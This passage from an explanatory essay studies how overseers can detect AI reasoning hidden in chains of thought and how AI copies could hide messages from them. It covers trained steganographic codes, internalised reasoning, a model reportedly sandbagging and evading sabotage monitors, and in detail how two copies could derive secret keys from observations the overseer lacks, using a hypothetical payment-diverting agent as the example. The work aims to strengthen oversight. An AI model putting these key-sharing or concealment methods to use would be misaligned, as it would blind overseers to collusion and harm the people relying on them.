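Internalised reasoning is possible because a model processes each token through a series of layers, and later positions can read the thousands of intermediate numbers those layers produce, as well as the token. The token itself, if drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, carries at most about 17 bits. But a result computed in layer 20 is available only from layer 21 onwards, even at later positions. A model that followed a ball in a shell game move by move, and needed ten of its 60 layers for each move, would run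 out of layers after six moves. It would then have to write down the ball's position so that the next step could start from that token in the first layer. Some problems, such as running totals, have shortcuts that let a model combine many steps in parallel.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) measures how much models can do without written reasoning. It compares 13 models' immediate answers to arithmetic problems with their answers after filler, the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler was identical for every problem, so it could not contain the working. It still raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8 to 57.0 percent on problems with several steps and from 71.8 to 81.8 percent on four-digit multiplication. Some other models did not improve. The gains may not all come from extra calculation, because in one test a Qwen model improved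 even when the filler positions had no access to the question.

In all these cases, a replay reproduces the model's behaviour and its intermediate numbers. The cases differ in what the overseer can learn by editing the text.

| Kind of reasoning | Effect of editing the text in a replay | Where the overseer can find the content |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | The answer depends on particular tokens | In the tokens, given the code, and perhaps in the intermediate numbers |
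| Internalised | Little effect if the model still has some text to process | Only in the intermediate numbers |
| Hard to read | An effect only if the model uses the unclear words | In the tokens, once somebody works out the usage |
| Vacuous | No effect | Nowhere, because the text did no work |

### Cutting off or replacing the reasoning

The overseer can stop the payer's notes after each line and make the payer produce a schedule immediately. Suppose the schedule is right in 50 percent of runs without any notes and in 90 percent with all nine lines. If two lines are enough to reach 90 percent, the payer didn't need the other seven to get this answer. Baherwani and colleagues cite a finding by Boppana and colleagues (2026) that a model's final answer can be read from its intermediate numbers long before a monitor can find it in the reasoning.

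If accuracy instead rises gradually to 90 percent, the later lines are helping, but that may only be because they give the payer more positions at which to calculate. The overseer can check by replacing the missing lines with the same amount of filler. If accuracy recovers, the payer needed the extra positions rather than the content of the lines.

A training experiment by Baherwani and colleagues shows why this control matters. They had a Qwen model reason about two questions in turn, rewarded it for answering the second correctly, and penalised it if a monitor saw work on the second question in the reasoning about the first. After training, the model answered 96.5 percent of the second questions correctly. Deleting the first piece of reasoning lowered this to 94.4 percent, but replacing it with a single random token restored the full accuracy. The drop occurred because the model had come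 to rely on having something in that position, so it isn't evidence that the reasoning contained hidden work.

### Changing one value

More direct evidence comes from changing one value in the reasoning and checking whether the error reaches the answer. Skaf and colleagues did this with a small Qwen model on a coin-flip task. The model was told which side was up at the start and whether each flip landed on the same side as before, and had to name the final side. Training penalised the words "heads" and "tails", so the model had replaced them with letters. In one run it used "R" for heads and "L" for tails.

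| Text inserted at the start of the reasoning | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| The label for the first flip, with no letter | 98% |
| The label and "R" | 56% |
| The label and "L" | 55% |

If the inserted letter was wrong in half of the problems, and the model was still right 98 percent of the time when the letter was correct, the model was right only about 13 percent of the time when the letter was wrong. It usually continued from the false value. The result shows that the letters carry the state of the coin. It also helps establish what they mean, since a person might have read "R" and "L" as right and left.

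In the accounts department, the overseer could replace one instance of the word "prompt" with "reliable" and see whether the payer schedules a payment that overdraws the account. If it does, the payer's decision depends on the word. If it doesn't, the payer may have recalculated the balance from the ledger, and the overseer should try the same change later in the notes, where recalculation takes more steps.

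### Rewording the reasoning

The overseer can also have another model reword the notes and let the payer continue from the new version. The result is easiest to interpret as the share of the reasoning's benefit that survives:

share surviving = (accuracy with reworded notes − accuracy without notes) / (accuracy with original notes − accuracy without notes).

If the payer is right 50 percent of the time without notes, 90 percent with its own notes and 82 percent with the reworded ones, then 32 of the 40 points of improvement, or 80 percent, remain after rewording. The other 20 percent may have depended on the exact wording. It may also have been lost because the unfamiliar text affected the model or because the rewording dropped ordinary content, so the overseer should check that the new version still contains every stated fact.

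A share near 100 percent shows that the payer doesn't need its exact words. But a code can survive rewording, for example if "reliable" becomes "dependable" and "prompt" becomes "punctual". So can internalised reasoning, since it never depended on the words.

Paraphrasing can also be part of training. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) cites an experiment in which Fabien Roger trained Claude 3.7 to work from paraphrased reasoning and found no sign of encoded reasoning. Karpov treats this as weak evidence that models of that generation did not use it.

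### Having the same model translate

A duplicate of the payer can read the notes and explain them in plain English. The duplicate may answer falsely, or it may solve the problem itself and present the solution as a translation. It has the ledger in its context, so it could calculate the balance after the fourth payment without decoding the word "prompt". The overseer can test this by changing that word before asking. If the duplicate still gives the true balance, it isn't reading the balance from the notes.

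If the duplicate's translation reflects such changes, the duplicate can read the code. To find out whether the payer itself uses the code, the overseer needs the replay in which one value changes.

*NEST* also uses a translator from the same model, but gives it the encoding instructions along with the text. The translator judges whether the writer tried to follow the instructions and what message the text contains, so its success would not show that a model can discover an unknown code. Karpov also found that a model's account of its own text can be wrong. In 6 of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 refused to hide anything but then partly complied in the same response.

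### Reading the intermediate numbers

An overseer with the weights can look for the translation inside the model. After its last layer, a real model scores the candidates for its next token, as in the refund example. The logit lens applies the same scoring to the numbers from an earlier layer, to see which token the model would choose if it stopped there.

Fang and Marks tested the technique on a model they had trained to reason in ROT-13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. The model still answered in English. They asked it 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state where a certain astronaut was born. In the later-middle layers, the logit lens often produced the English word that the model was about to write in cipher. A small model then turned these words into readable paragraphs, and a larger model graded the paragraphs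 against the true reasoning. The results were best when Fang and Marks kept only the words with high scores. The method used no information about the cipher.

The cipher was an easy case, though, because the model had learned to reason in English first, and light training on converted text may have left its English intermediate steps in place. Fang and Marks caution that a code that emerged from reinforcement learning might be more complex and correspond less closely to English.

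Internalised reasoning can leave similar traces. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that filler raised Kimi K2.5's accuracy from 39 to 48 percent on sums that required recalling two facts, and from 31 to 46 percent on systems of equations. For the sums, the logit lens showed the two numbers at different filler positions and their total in the late layers, so the working was partly readable even though none of it appeared in the text. An overseer who can only query the model could not have used this method.

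### Attempts to train encoded reasoning

Skaf and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and a program adjusts its weights to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each response earned points for a correct answer and lost points for each forbidden string it contained, but nobody told the model to use a code.

On multiplication problems, the model replaced the forbidden signs and words with others that meant the same thing. When the researchers banned more signs and words, it used another equivalent. A person could still follow the working easily. The coin task was a better test of encoding because the replacement letters had no prior connection with heads or tails.

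In a third task, a model answered questions about what characters in a story believed, and the training penalised the use of certain names. The model learned to replace those names with nicknames, initials or other substitutes, while its scores on the questions stayed about the same. It also replaced names that had never appeared in training, so it had learned a general habit of substitution. A developer who trains a model to avoid some words in its reasoning may therefore also change how it writes about related matters that the training did not penalise.

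Skaf and colleagues call this steganographic, because the string checker could not detect the reasoning and the model still used it. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, reserve the term for reasoning that looks as though it is about something else. The coin notes don't meet that standard, since anyone can see that they record a series of flips. The two groups disagree about which monitor the reasoning must evade, and a list of forbidden words is a far weaker monitor than a person or another language model.

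The training often stalled. In the final version of the coin experiment, only one of three runs learned to avoid the penalty and still answer correctly. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, which reports the coin and multiplication experiments, attributes this mainly to the difficulty of exploration, because reinforcement learning can strengthen a response only after the model produces it. If a model produced a workable code once in 100,000 attempts, training in batches of 256 would include one about every 390 batches.

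Several observations support this explanation. Successful runs often made no progress for a long time and then improved suddenly. The model learned quickly and consistently when the prompt suggested a code, and it also learned faster when the researchers added ready-made successes to the training batches. When the model could get past the string checker more easily, such as with a synonym or a misspelling, it did that and never developed a code. But the models were small, with three billion weights in most runs, and a large developer would train on many more attempts.

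### How much models can hide

Many models can translate simple ciphers, but reasoning in them is harder. Karpov cites *All Code, No Thought* (2025), by Guo, Sleight and Roger, as strong evidence that current models lose accuracy when they reason in nontrivial ciphers. Fang and Marks could not get any of the open models they tried to reason coherently in ROT-13 just by asking, even about the capital of Hawaii, and had to train one on about 85,500 converted responses.

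Disguising the reasoning as ordinary text adds another demand. The first version of *NEST* tested 28 models on hiding a simple sequence of numbers in an answer to an everyday question. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, correctly hiding 92 percent of the numbers when the sequence had four digits in total, 78 percent with eight digits and 29 percent with 16. In 83 trials, other models had to hide their working for a maths problem, and no response did so correctly. GPT-5.2 gave the right answer twice, but its hidden text did not work, so it had probably solved those problems internally.

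The later version of *NEST* covers 34 models and compares hidden reasoning with meaningless filler. In every combination of model and task family, the models did better when they wrote filler than when they tried to hide their reasoning.

Schulz and colleagues directly compared three abilities: hiding a given message, reasoning in an undisguised code, and reasoning in ordinary-looking text. Their tasks included running totals and a shell game with five cups. The table leaves out one unusual cover task.

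| How the models learned | Hiding a given message | Reasoning in an open code | Reasoning in ordinary-looking text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples (eight models) | Several were accurate and inconspicuous | Only GPT-5.5 beat its score without reasoning | None beat its score without reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning (one Qwen model) | Nearly perfect after about 100 steps | Nearly perfect almost at once | 69% of values correct after 760 steps |
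| Training on worked examples (six models) | 300 to 2,100 steps | Within 200 steps | 900 to 10,200 steps in 6 of 11 cases, not learned in the other 5 |

The 69 percent is only 19 points above the 50 percent that guessing would give. The Qwen model got the first of five values right and was close to guessing from the third onwards. Schulz and colleagues think that models with results like these work out the first few values internally and then write them into the text, which is hiding a message rather than reasoning. They suggest, but did not test, that the full task is hard because the model must read its last hidden value, update it, encode the new one and continue the ordinary text while producing a single token.

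The unusual cover task was repetitive and left the model many arbitrary choices. On it, GPT-5.5 solved 92 percent of the hidden problems after seeing instructions and examples, compared with 46 percent without reasoning. Within about 20 steps of reinforcement learning, the Qwen model was getting 100 percent of values correct, and a larger Qwen model learned the behaviour even when rewarded only for its final answer. When the researchers changed a value late in the hidden working, none of the successful models recovered the true sequence. Most carried the error forward, as the coin model had. Agents make many arbitrary choices in their normal work, and Schulz and colleagues recommend that monitors pay particular attention to these choices.

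The models in these experiments were asked or trained to hide their reasoning, so the results measure their ability to do so rather than their tendency. The results may underestimate the ability of the most capable models, because those models received only instructions and examples, while the smaller ones were trained.

### What OpenAI reports about GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning and actions whether it is misbehaving. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage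 tasks. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can disguise its reasoning as unrelated text.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, quotes figures from OpenAI's technical report on the model Astra. When OpenAI told models how to write their reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. In another test, Astra had to solve a maths problem alongside its main task without alerting a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions. Astra solved the problems, but the monitor, which was looking for irrelevant maths, detected it every time.

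OpenAI infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning. The commentary disagrees, because a model can write down useful facts without revealing their purpose. For example, a model that handles payments and plans to divert money could openly note the account balance and the bank's cut-off time. Those notes are not encoded, so an accurate translation would reveal nothing more. The overseer would have to learn the plan from a replay of the model's later actions.

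Astra may also need to write less text to do the same amount of reasoning. According to the commentary, the UK AI Security Institute found it by far the best GPT model at working without a chain of thought, although the institute had limited time and warned that Astra might have seen some of the test problems in training. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped design, which passes its intermediate numbers through some layers more than once. In the shell game example, a model that ran all 60 layers twice could follow 12 moves instead of six before it had to write anything down. OpenAI attributes the fall in monitorability to greater capability, not to this design. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking looping further, until none of a model's reasoning steps were readable. An overseer with the weights could still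 replay such a model exactly, but would have to find its reasoning in the intermediate numbers.

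## Keys drawn from observations the overseer lacks

An overseer who has a model's whole context can reproduce its reasoning, even if nobody can translate that reasoning yet. But if two copies have both seen something that is missing from the overseer's records, they can use it as a key to hide messages. The harder it is for the overseer to guess what the copies saw, the stronger the key. The weights help the overseer only to the extent that they make this easier to guess.

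### Two shared bits

The four verdicts in the invoice example can be numbered 0 (in order), 1 (wrong amount), 2 (duplicate) and 3 (suspected fraud), and each wording takes the number of the verdict it stood for in the original code. Suppose both copies have read two random bits in a delivery note, which make a number k from 0 to 3. The reviewer adds k to the number of its verdict, going back to 0 after 3, and uses the wording with that number. If the amount is wrong (1) and k is 3, the result is 0, so the reviewer writes "I have checked invoice 1182." The payer subtracts k and recovers "wrong amount".

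The overseer knows this rule and has the weights, but it does not have the note. The overseer reads the message "My check of invoice 1182 is complete", which is wording 1.

| Value of k | What wording 1 means |
|---|---|
| 0 | Wrong amount |
| 1 | In order |
| 2 | Suspected fraud |
| 3 | Duplicate |

When the overseer ran the reviewer under each possible verdict, the same sentence gave a 77 percent probability that the amount was wrong. The shift removes that evidence. Let q(w | v) be the probability that the reviewer would choose wording w for verdict v without a shift, and suppose it always uses one of the four wordings. Since each value of k is equally likely, the probability of any particular wording is now

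P(wording | v) = ¼ × [q(0 | v) + q(1 | v) + q(2 | v) + q(3 | v)] = ¼,

whatever the verdict. Bayes' rule therefore returns the probabilities the overseer started with, which are 25 percent each if the verdicts were equally likely. The overseer can still run the payer with each value of k in its context, but the duplicate will recover a different verdict each time.

### How much key a message needs

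Shannon proved that any scheme needs at least four keys to protect the verdict perfectly. All four verdicts must still be possible after the overseer reads a wording, and each needs a different key because the payer decodes a wording to only one verdict under any one key.

The general result uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability P(x),

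H(X) = Σ P(x) × log₂(1/P(x)),

which is two bits for four equally likely verdicts and 20 bits for about a million equally likely keys. Perfect secrecy requires the entropy of the key to be at least that of the message. Renner and Wolf, in *New Bounds in Secret-Key Agreement*, derive this from the fact that learning something with entropy H can change the amount of information two other quantities share by at most H. Without the key, the wording contains no information about the verdict. With the key, it determines the verdict completely. The key must account for the whole difference, so its entropy can't be smaller than the verdict's.

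A key therefore runs out, and at two bits per verdict, 40 shared bits protect only 20 invoices. If the copies then reuse a value of k, the difference between two wordings equals the difference between the two verdicts, which leaves only four of the 16 possible pairs of verdicts. A reused shift is also weaker than a reused pairing, because an overseer who learns one invoice's true state can find k and decode everything else the copies encoded with it.

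### When the copies have seen different things

Two copies with different jobs will rarely observe exactly the same things. In 1993, Ueli Maurer examined how two parties can make a secret key from observations that are related but not identical, while an eavesdropper hears everything they say to each other. Ahlswede and Csiszar (1993) independently posed the same problem in *Common randomness in information theory and cryptography. I. Secret sharing* and introduced the term key-capacity for the amount of key available.

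Call the reviewer's observation X, the payer's Y and the overseer's Z. The theory assumes that the three parties receive many independent sets of observations, for example one for each day's deliveries. The copies may then exchange any number of messages, all of which the overseer reads but cannot alter. The secret-key rate S(X;Y‖Z) is the largest number of key bits per set of observations that they can obtain under three conditions:

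- Both copies end up with the same key, except with a negligible probability.
- All possible keys are equally likely.
- The overseer's observations and the copies' messages together reveal almost nothing about the key.

To calculate the rate, write H(X|Z) for the entropy that X still has for somebody who knows Z. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X, and I(X;Y|Z) is the same amount for somebody who already knows Z. The rate lies between two bounds:

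I(X;Y) − I(X;Z) ≤ S(X;Y‖Z) ≤ I(X;Y|Z).

The lower bound is how much more the payer knows than the overseer about what the reviewer saw. It also holds with the payer and reviewer swapped, and the larger of the two values applies. The upper bound is the information the copies still share given what the overseer saw.

Suppose that both copies have seen the same thing, so Y = X. Knowing X removes all uncertainty about X, so I(X;X) = H(X), and the lower bound becomes

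H(X) − I(X;Z) = H(X) − [H(X) − H(X|Z)] = H(X|Z).

The upper bound, I(X;X|Z), also equals H(X|Z), so the copies can obtain exactly as many bits of key as the overseer has bits of uncertainty about what they saw. If both copies have read a random six-digit reference number and the overseer has no record of it, they can obtain 19.9 bits of key. If the overseer has a blurred scan that shows the first four digits, 100 numbers remain possible and the copies can obtain 6.6 bits, enough for three verdicts.

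If the overseer has recorded everything both copies saw, H(X|Z) is zero. Maurer showed that two parties who begin with nothing hidden from the eavesdropper can't create a perfectly secret key, however long they talk. This agrees with the replay argument. The weights are part of Z, so they add nothing to the key. The theory assumes the overseer has unlimited computing power, so it doesn't cover codes that are secure only because breaking them would take too long. Copies with private random numbers might use such codes.

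### When everyone's records contain errors

The upper and lower bounds are also equal in a case where the records contain errors. Suppose each delivery note has a box that the driver ticks at random. The reviewer always reads the box correctly, but the payer's scan is wrong for 5 percent of notes. The overseer has its own scan, whose errors are independent of the payer's.

| Errors in the overseer's scan | Key bits per note |
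|---|---|
| No scan at all | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.49 |
| 5% | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.04 |
| None | 0 |

The copies can keep some secrecy even from an overseer whose records are as accurate as the payer's. The overseer's errors fall on different notes from the payer's, and the copies can exchange messages to correct the payer's errors. These messages help the overseer less because they are about differences between the copies' readings. Renner and Wolf note that the secret-key rate can be positive even when its lower bound is negative, so the copies may still be able to form a key when the overseer has better records than either of them.

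The upper bound, I(X;Y|Z), can be too high. Suppose that each copy sees its own coin toss, and the overseer learns only whether the two tosses match. Once we know whether they match, either toss determines the other, so the bound is one bit. But the tosses are independent, so the copies can't get a key from them. Maurer and Wolf tightened the bound by letting the overseer discard or blur part of Z before the bound is calculated, and they called the result the intrinsic information.

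Renner and Wolf showed that the intrinsic information is also sometimes higher than the true key rate. In half of the cases in their example, the copies and the overseer all see the same coin toss. In the other half, each copy sees a separate toss and the overseer learns only whether the tosses match. The copies can tell which kind of case they are in, but the overseer can't, so it doesn't know how to interpret its observation. The intrinsic information is 1.5 bits, while the true rate is one bit, the bit that distinguishes the two kinds of case.

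Their proof also depends on the result that if the overseer obtains an additional observation U, the key rate falls by at most H(U). In the example, learning which kind of case it is would leave the copies with no key. That fact has one bit of uncertainty, so the copies can't have had more than one bit of key before the overseer learned it. In the accounts department, recovering a missing document with ten bits of uncertainty removes at most ten bits from the copies' key, which isn't enough for an overseer who is 40 bits short.

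### Making one key from two similar readings

The two copies' keys must match exactly. If the payer's value of k is off by one, it decodes every verdict wrongly. But the copies may have read different scans of one document, just as a fingerprint reader never gets the same image twice. *Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008) describes a way to turn such readings into a key. A fuzzy extractor produces the same nearly random string from any two inputs that are sufficiently close. Closeness can mean, for example, that few characters differ or that two lists share most of their items.

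TU Berlin's *Secret Key Generation from Common Randomness* describes a related procedure. One party sends a public hint that lets the other correct its reading. Both then use a function to shorten the corrected reading and remove whatever the hint revealed.

The hint shortens the key the copies can use, because the overseer reads it too. Suppose the reviewer has read seven random binary digits and the payer's version differs in at most one of them. The payer then has eight possibilities to consider, either no error or an error in one of the seven places, and a three-bit hint is enough to identify the right one. The hint also cuts the overseer's candidates for the reviewer's digits from 2⁷ = 128 to 2⁴ = 16. This leaves the copies with four bits of key, enough for two verdicts.

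The copies could avoid sending a hint by using a coarser detail. Two scans may show a delivery's weight as 412 and 417 kilograms, but both show that it weighed more than 400. Coarser details match more often, but they contain less information, so the overseer can guess them more easily.

These results set limits for parties who carry out each step without error, and current models may fall well short of those limits. For example, the GPT-4 copies that Motwani and colleagues tested usually failed to agree on a scheme with several steps. An overseer who uses the theory to decide which records to keep will therefore tend to overestimate the danger, as long as it has correctly listed what the copies have seen.

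### The cost of guessing

An overseer who lacks part of the payer's context can try every possibility for the missing part. For each candidate, the overseer inserts it into the context, replays the payer and sees how the payer interprets the message. Each missing bit doubles the number of candidates. The table assumes that one replay costs a tenth of a cent.

| Missing bits | Candidates | Cost of trying them all |
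|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | Less than a cent |
| 10 | 1,024 | About $1 |
| 20 | About a million | About $1,000 |
| 30 | About 1.1 billion | About $1.1 million |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | About $1.1 billion |

If all candidates are equally likely and the overseer stops when it finds the right one, it will use about half as much compute on average as testing them all. If responses are inconsistent and each candidate needs 25 replays, it will use 25 times as much compute as with one replay each.

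A single verdict is too short for the overseer to recognise the right candidate. If the overseer is missing 20 bits, it spends $1,000 trying every candidate and finds that about 262,000 of them produce each of the four possible verdicts.

If the copies use one short key throughout a longer hidden message, the overseer can usually identify the key after 13 letters. This follows from Shannon's formula for the unicity distance, by which 40 bits of uncertainty about the key require 40/3.2 = 12.5 letters of hidden English. At two bits per message, the reviewer would need 31 messages to send 13 letters. If the copies use fresh key bits for every message, the overseer's uncertainty about the key grows as fast as the text, so the overseer can never narrow the search to one answer.

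Trying a candidate can take far less compute than a full replay. One way to save compute is to guess the code instead of the observation. A delivery note may contain 40 bits that the overseer doesn't know, but if the copies use it only to choose among 24 pairings of wordings and verdicts, the overseer has only 24 codes to try.

An overseer who knows the rule that connects the note to the code can also test candidates with an ordinary program. At a million candidates per second, the program would test all 40-bit candidates in about 13 days, while replays at a thousand per second would take 35 years.

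The overseer may be able to use the weights to find that rule. It can write a few thousand delivery notes, replay the payer with each one, and look for the details that change how the payer interprets a given wording. If only the last digit of the reference number matters, the overseer can ignore everything else in the note.

The overseer can also split some searches into parts. Suppose 40 missing bits come from two separate documents of 20 bits each. If the overseer can check guesses about each document separately, for example because the first affects only the messages about one supplier and the second only those about another, it needs about 2.1 million replays in total, at a cost of $2,100. If every message depends on both documents, it has to try all the combinations, at a cost of $1.1 billion.

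When no shortcut of this kind exists, the overseer can still reduce the computation each run needs. The software can process the context before the missing document once, store the intermediate numbers, and then process only the remaining text for each candidate. An overseer who has the rest of the reviewer's context can also compute the probability of the actual message under each candidate instead of generating a new response. These methods might reduce the computation by a factor of ten or a hundred, but each factor of ten offsets only 3.3 missing bits.

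### Why predictable observations make weak keys

A key drawn from an observation can be much easier to guess than the number of possible values suggests. An amount between $0.01 and $10,000 has a million possible values, or about 20 bits. But if a supplier sends the same bill every month, the overseer will probably guess the amount on the first try. A delivery date within the past 30 days provides less than five bits, even if every day is equally likely. A public exchange rate provides none, because the overseer can look it up.

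Even entropy can be misleading for a single observation, because it is an average. Suppose half of all delivery notes have the comment "no damage", and the other half have one of about a million equally likely comments. The entropy is

½ × 1 + ½ × 21 = 11 bits,

which suggests a search through about 2,000 candidates. In fact, the overseer's first guess is right half the time. Renner and Wolf define another measure, min-entropy, which depends only on the most likely value:

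H∞(X) = −log₂(max P(x)).

The min-entropy of the comments is one bit, which correctly measures the danger to a sender who relies on a single note. Min-entropy is never larger than entropy, and the two are equal when all possible values are equally likely.

Dodis and colleagues designed fuzzy extractors to accept inputs whose possible values are not equally likely. The extractor turns an observation into a shorter, nearly uniform key, but it can't make the observation harder to guess. If the overseer guesses the observation, it can run the same extractor and get the same key.

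A language model is a good tool for such guesses. The overseer can give the payer's model everything it knows about a delivery, have the model compute the probabilities of different versions of the missing note, and try the most likely version first. Suppose there are about a trillion possible notes (40 missing bits), but a thousand of them account for 90 percent of the probability. Searching those thousand costs $1 and finds the right note nine times in ten.

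But a key doesn't require much unpredictable text. At Shannon's estimate of about 1.5 bits per letter, 27 letters of ordinary English carry about 40 bits. A five-word remark by the driver could therefore make an exhaustive search too expensive for most overseers, whereas a page of standard terms and conditions would add almost no difficulty. An overseer who has to choose which records to keep should consider how hard they would be to reconstruct rather than how long they are.

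### A secret prompt as the key

In the method proposed by Norelli and Bronstein (2025), in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, the receiver needs both the exact model and a secret prompt to recover the hidden text. They consider an outsider who has the model and knows the method but lacks the prompt. To be certain of finding it by trial and error, the outsider might have to try as many as

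dˡ

prompts, where d is the size of the vocabulary and l is the length of the prompt in tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prompt of three tokens has 10¹⁵ possibilities, and at a tenth of a cent each they would cost a trillion dollars. Norelli and Bronstein call such a search "prohibitive, even for very short keys".

That figure is an upper limit because it includes meaningless combinations of tokens. The prompt will usually be a sensible instruction that fits the cover text, so an outsider could start with likely instructions. At Shannon's 1.5 bits per letter, a 15-letter phrase would have only about six million likely candidates. The real number would be higher, since such a short phrase provides little context for predicting each letter. Norelli and Bronstein leave open whether such a search could succeed, but note that a random string in the prompt would prevent it from working.

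Norelli and Bronstein point out that a wrong prompt can also produce a plausible hidden message, so an outsider who tries the right prompt but has no idea of the content may be unable to tell that the result is genuine. The model tends to assign the true message a higher probability than the texts that could hide it, but they found exceptions.

If the company's software supplied the prompt and logged it, the company's overseer has one candidate to try, which puts it in a much better position than this outsider. The overseer could face the same search as the outsider if the log contained the messages between the copies but not their instructions.

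### A shared history as the key

Two copies that have worked together share a history, and each automatically has its part of that history in its context. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that a receiver without the shared interaction history recovered hidden information at a rate near chance.

In the accounts department, the history might include past messages, the actions that followed and the results each copy saw. A monitor that reads one message at a time doesn't see this history, even if the company has stored it, and that gives the copies their advantage. The company can remove the advantage by giving the monitor the stored history, or by having it rerun the payer from the complete record.

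Copies may still be able to draw a strong key from their history when the overseer knows all but a few of its events. Suppose the log includes every message but not whether each of the last 20 payments went through. If success and failure were equally likely and independent, the overseer would face 20 bits of uncertainty. If 98 percent of payments succeed, it would face only about 2.8 bits, and a guess that all 20 succeeded would be right two times in three. Both copies would need to have seen the results to use them as a key.

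A summary of the history can leave similar gaps. For example, "the copies resolved three disputed invoices" omits the order of the disputes. There are six possible orders, so the summary leaves out about 2.6 bits if all six are equally likely.

### Keys that arrive after the message

The receiver doesn't need the key when the message arrives. Decoding with Norelli and Bronstein's method requires only the stored text, the model and the prompt, so a receiver who learns the prompt later can still recover the hidden message.

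Suppose the reviewer reads a delivery note on Monday, uses it to choose k and sends its message. The payer doesn't see the note until Thursday, so a replay of the payer on Monday, with its complete context, will treat all four wordings alike. The overseer may correctly conclude that the payer has recovered nothing, but not that the message is harmless, because on Thursday the payer may reread it and hold the payment.

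To predict that decision, the overseer must continue the replay to Thursday and include the note. If o stands for everything the payer observes after the message, its later response is

y = g(θ, c, m, o, r),

where g, θ, c, m and r are the software, weights, earlier context, message and fresh sampling noise, as before. Unlike r, o can contain information that is necessary for decoding, because the reviewer had already seen the note when it chose its wording.

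The same requirement limits which later observations can serve as keys. If nobody on Monday could have predicted Thursday's exchange rate, the reviewer could not have used that rate to encode its verdict. A rate that the reviewer could predict 60 percent of the time might work as an unreliable key. Thursday's observations may also reveal the verdict without the message, for example if the supplier sends a corrected invoice, and the overseer should not mistake this for decoding.

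An overseer with the reviewer's full context has the note on Monday, so it can decode the message before the payer does, without waiting until Thursday. In this case the overseer should therefore run the sender under each possible verdict, which can succeed immediately, rather than replay the receiver.

An overseer who lacks the note can also benefit from the delay. If the company has kept the message's exact wording, an overseer who obtains the note the following month can decode the message as easily as on the day it arrived. That may be too late to stop the payment, but the overseer can still use it to investigate and to decode other messages that used the same note. The payer also needs the original wording. If its software replaces Monday's messages with a summary before the note arrives on Thursday, the payer can't decode them.

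## What the overseer's records must contain

Two copies can't draw a secret key from an observation the overseer has also recorded. To completely rule out keys drawn from unrecorded observations, the overseer would have to save everything that enters either copy's context. Programmers who hunt for intermittent faults face much the same problem and have built tools that record every input that could change what a program does.

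### Record and replay in software

A programmer usually finds a fault by running the program repeatedly with the same input and stopping it at different points to look inside. *Execution replay and debugging* (2000), a survey of the field, explains that this fails for programs whose parts run in parallel, because the same input can produce a different run each time and the fault may not recur. The programmer can instead record enough about one run to make later runs follow it exactly, then stop and inspect the replay without disturbing the original run.

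*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017) describes how a debugger called rr does this for Linux programs. It draws a boundary around a group of programs and records everything that crosses the boundary from outside, plus anything inside that could differ on replay. If the recording is complete, the replay matches the original. The recorded inputs are mainly the results of system calls and the timing of interruptions. Because rr saves those results, it reproduces very little of the operating system's own state.

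The choice of boundary determines how hard the recording is. *A Particular Bug Trap* argues that recording everything that enters a personal computer is impractical because it would take hardware probes and nobody can reproduce the exact timing of a hard disk. The paper's solution is to run the whole operating system on a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose inputs are easier to capture.

Everything a language model observes reaches it as tokens or image data, so an overseer who saves exactly what went in has a record of every observation, whatever its source. Text also takes little storage. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 fits in four bytes, so a context of a million tokens takes up four megabytes.

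A replay in which the overseer changes something needs fuller records than an exact replay. The debugger in *Transition Watchpoints* (2017) logs outside events during the first run and returns the logged values in the same order on replay. This works as long as the program makes the same requests. But if the overseer rewords the reviewer's message, the payer may look up a different supplier, and the result won't be in the log. The overseer then needs the whole ledger as it stood that morning, not just the lines the payer read.

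The overseer's own questions can also contaminate the record. *Transition Watchpoints* notes that with some programming languages its recorder can't distinguish the programmer's exchanges with the debugger from the program's own input. An overseer who wants to ask a duplicate what a message means should ask in a separate branch of the replay and then discard that branch. Otherwise the question would stay in the context and affect everything afterward.

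### What enters a copy's context

Companies often save the parts of a context in different systems instead of the assembled sequence, and rely on being able to reassemble it. The table gives the usual practice for each kind of input, though companies vary.

| Input | What companies usually save | Can the overseer regenerate it? | What makes it unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A template and the values inserted into it | Yes, if both survive | Somebody edits the template and keeps no old version |
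| Tool results | The request, and sometimes the answer | Only if the tool would answer identically | The data behind the tool changes |
| Files | A name or link | Yes, if the storage system keeps old versions | Somebody overwrites or deletes the file |
| Images | A link or a reduced preview | Yes, from the original file and the same resizing software | The original is gone and the preview lacks the relevant detail |
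| Web pages | The address | Rarely, since an archive may hold a different version | The page changes, or the site generated it for one visitor |
| Stored memories | The current contents | Yes, from a history of edits | The software overwrites old entries |
| Summaries of earlier context | The summary, without the text it replaced | Not reliably, because a second run may word it differently | Nobody saved the summary the copy used |
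| Timing | The start and end of a run | Approximately | No clock readings survive |
| Messages held by another company | Nothing, or only the overseer's side | Only with that company's help | The company deletes them or refuses to share them |

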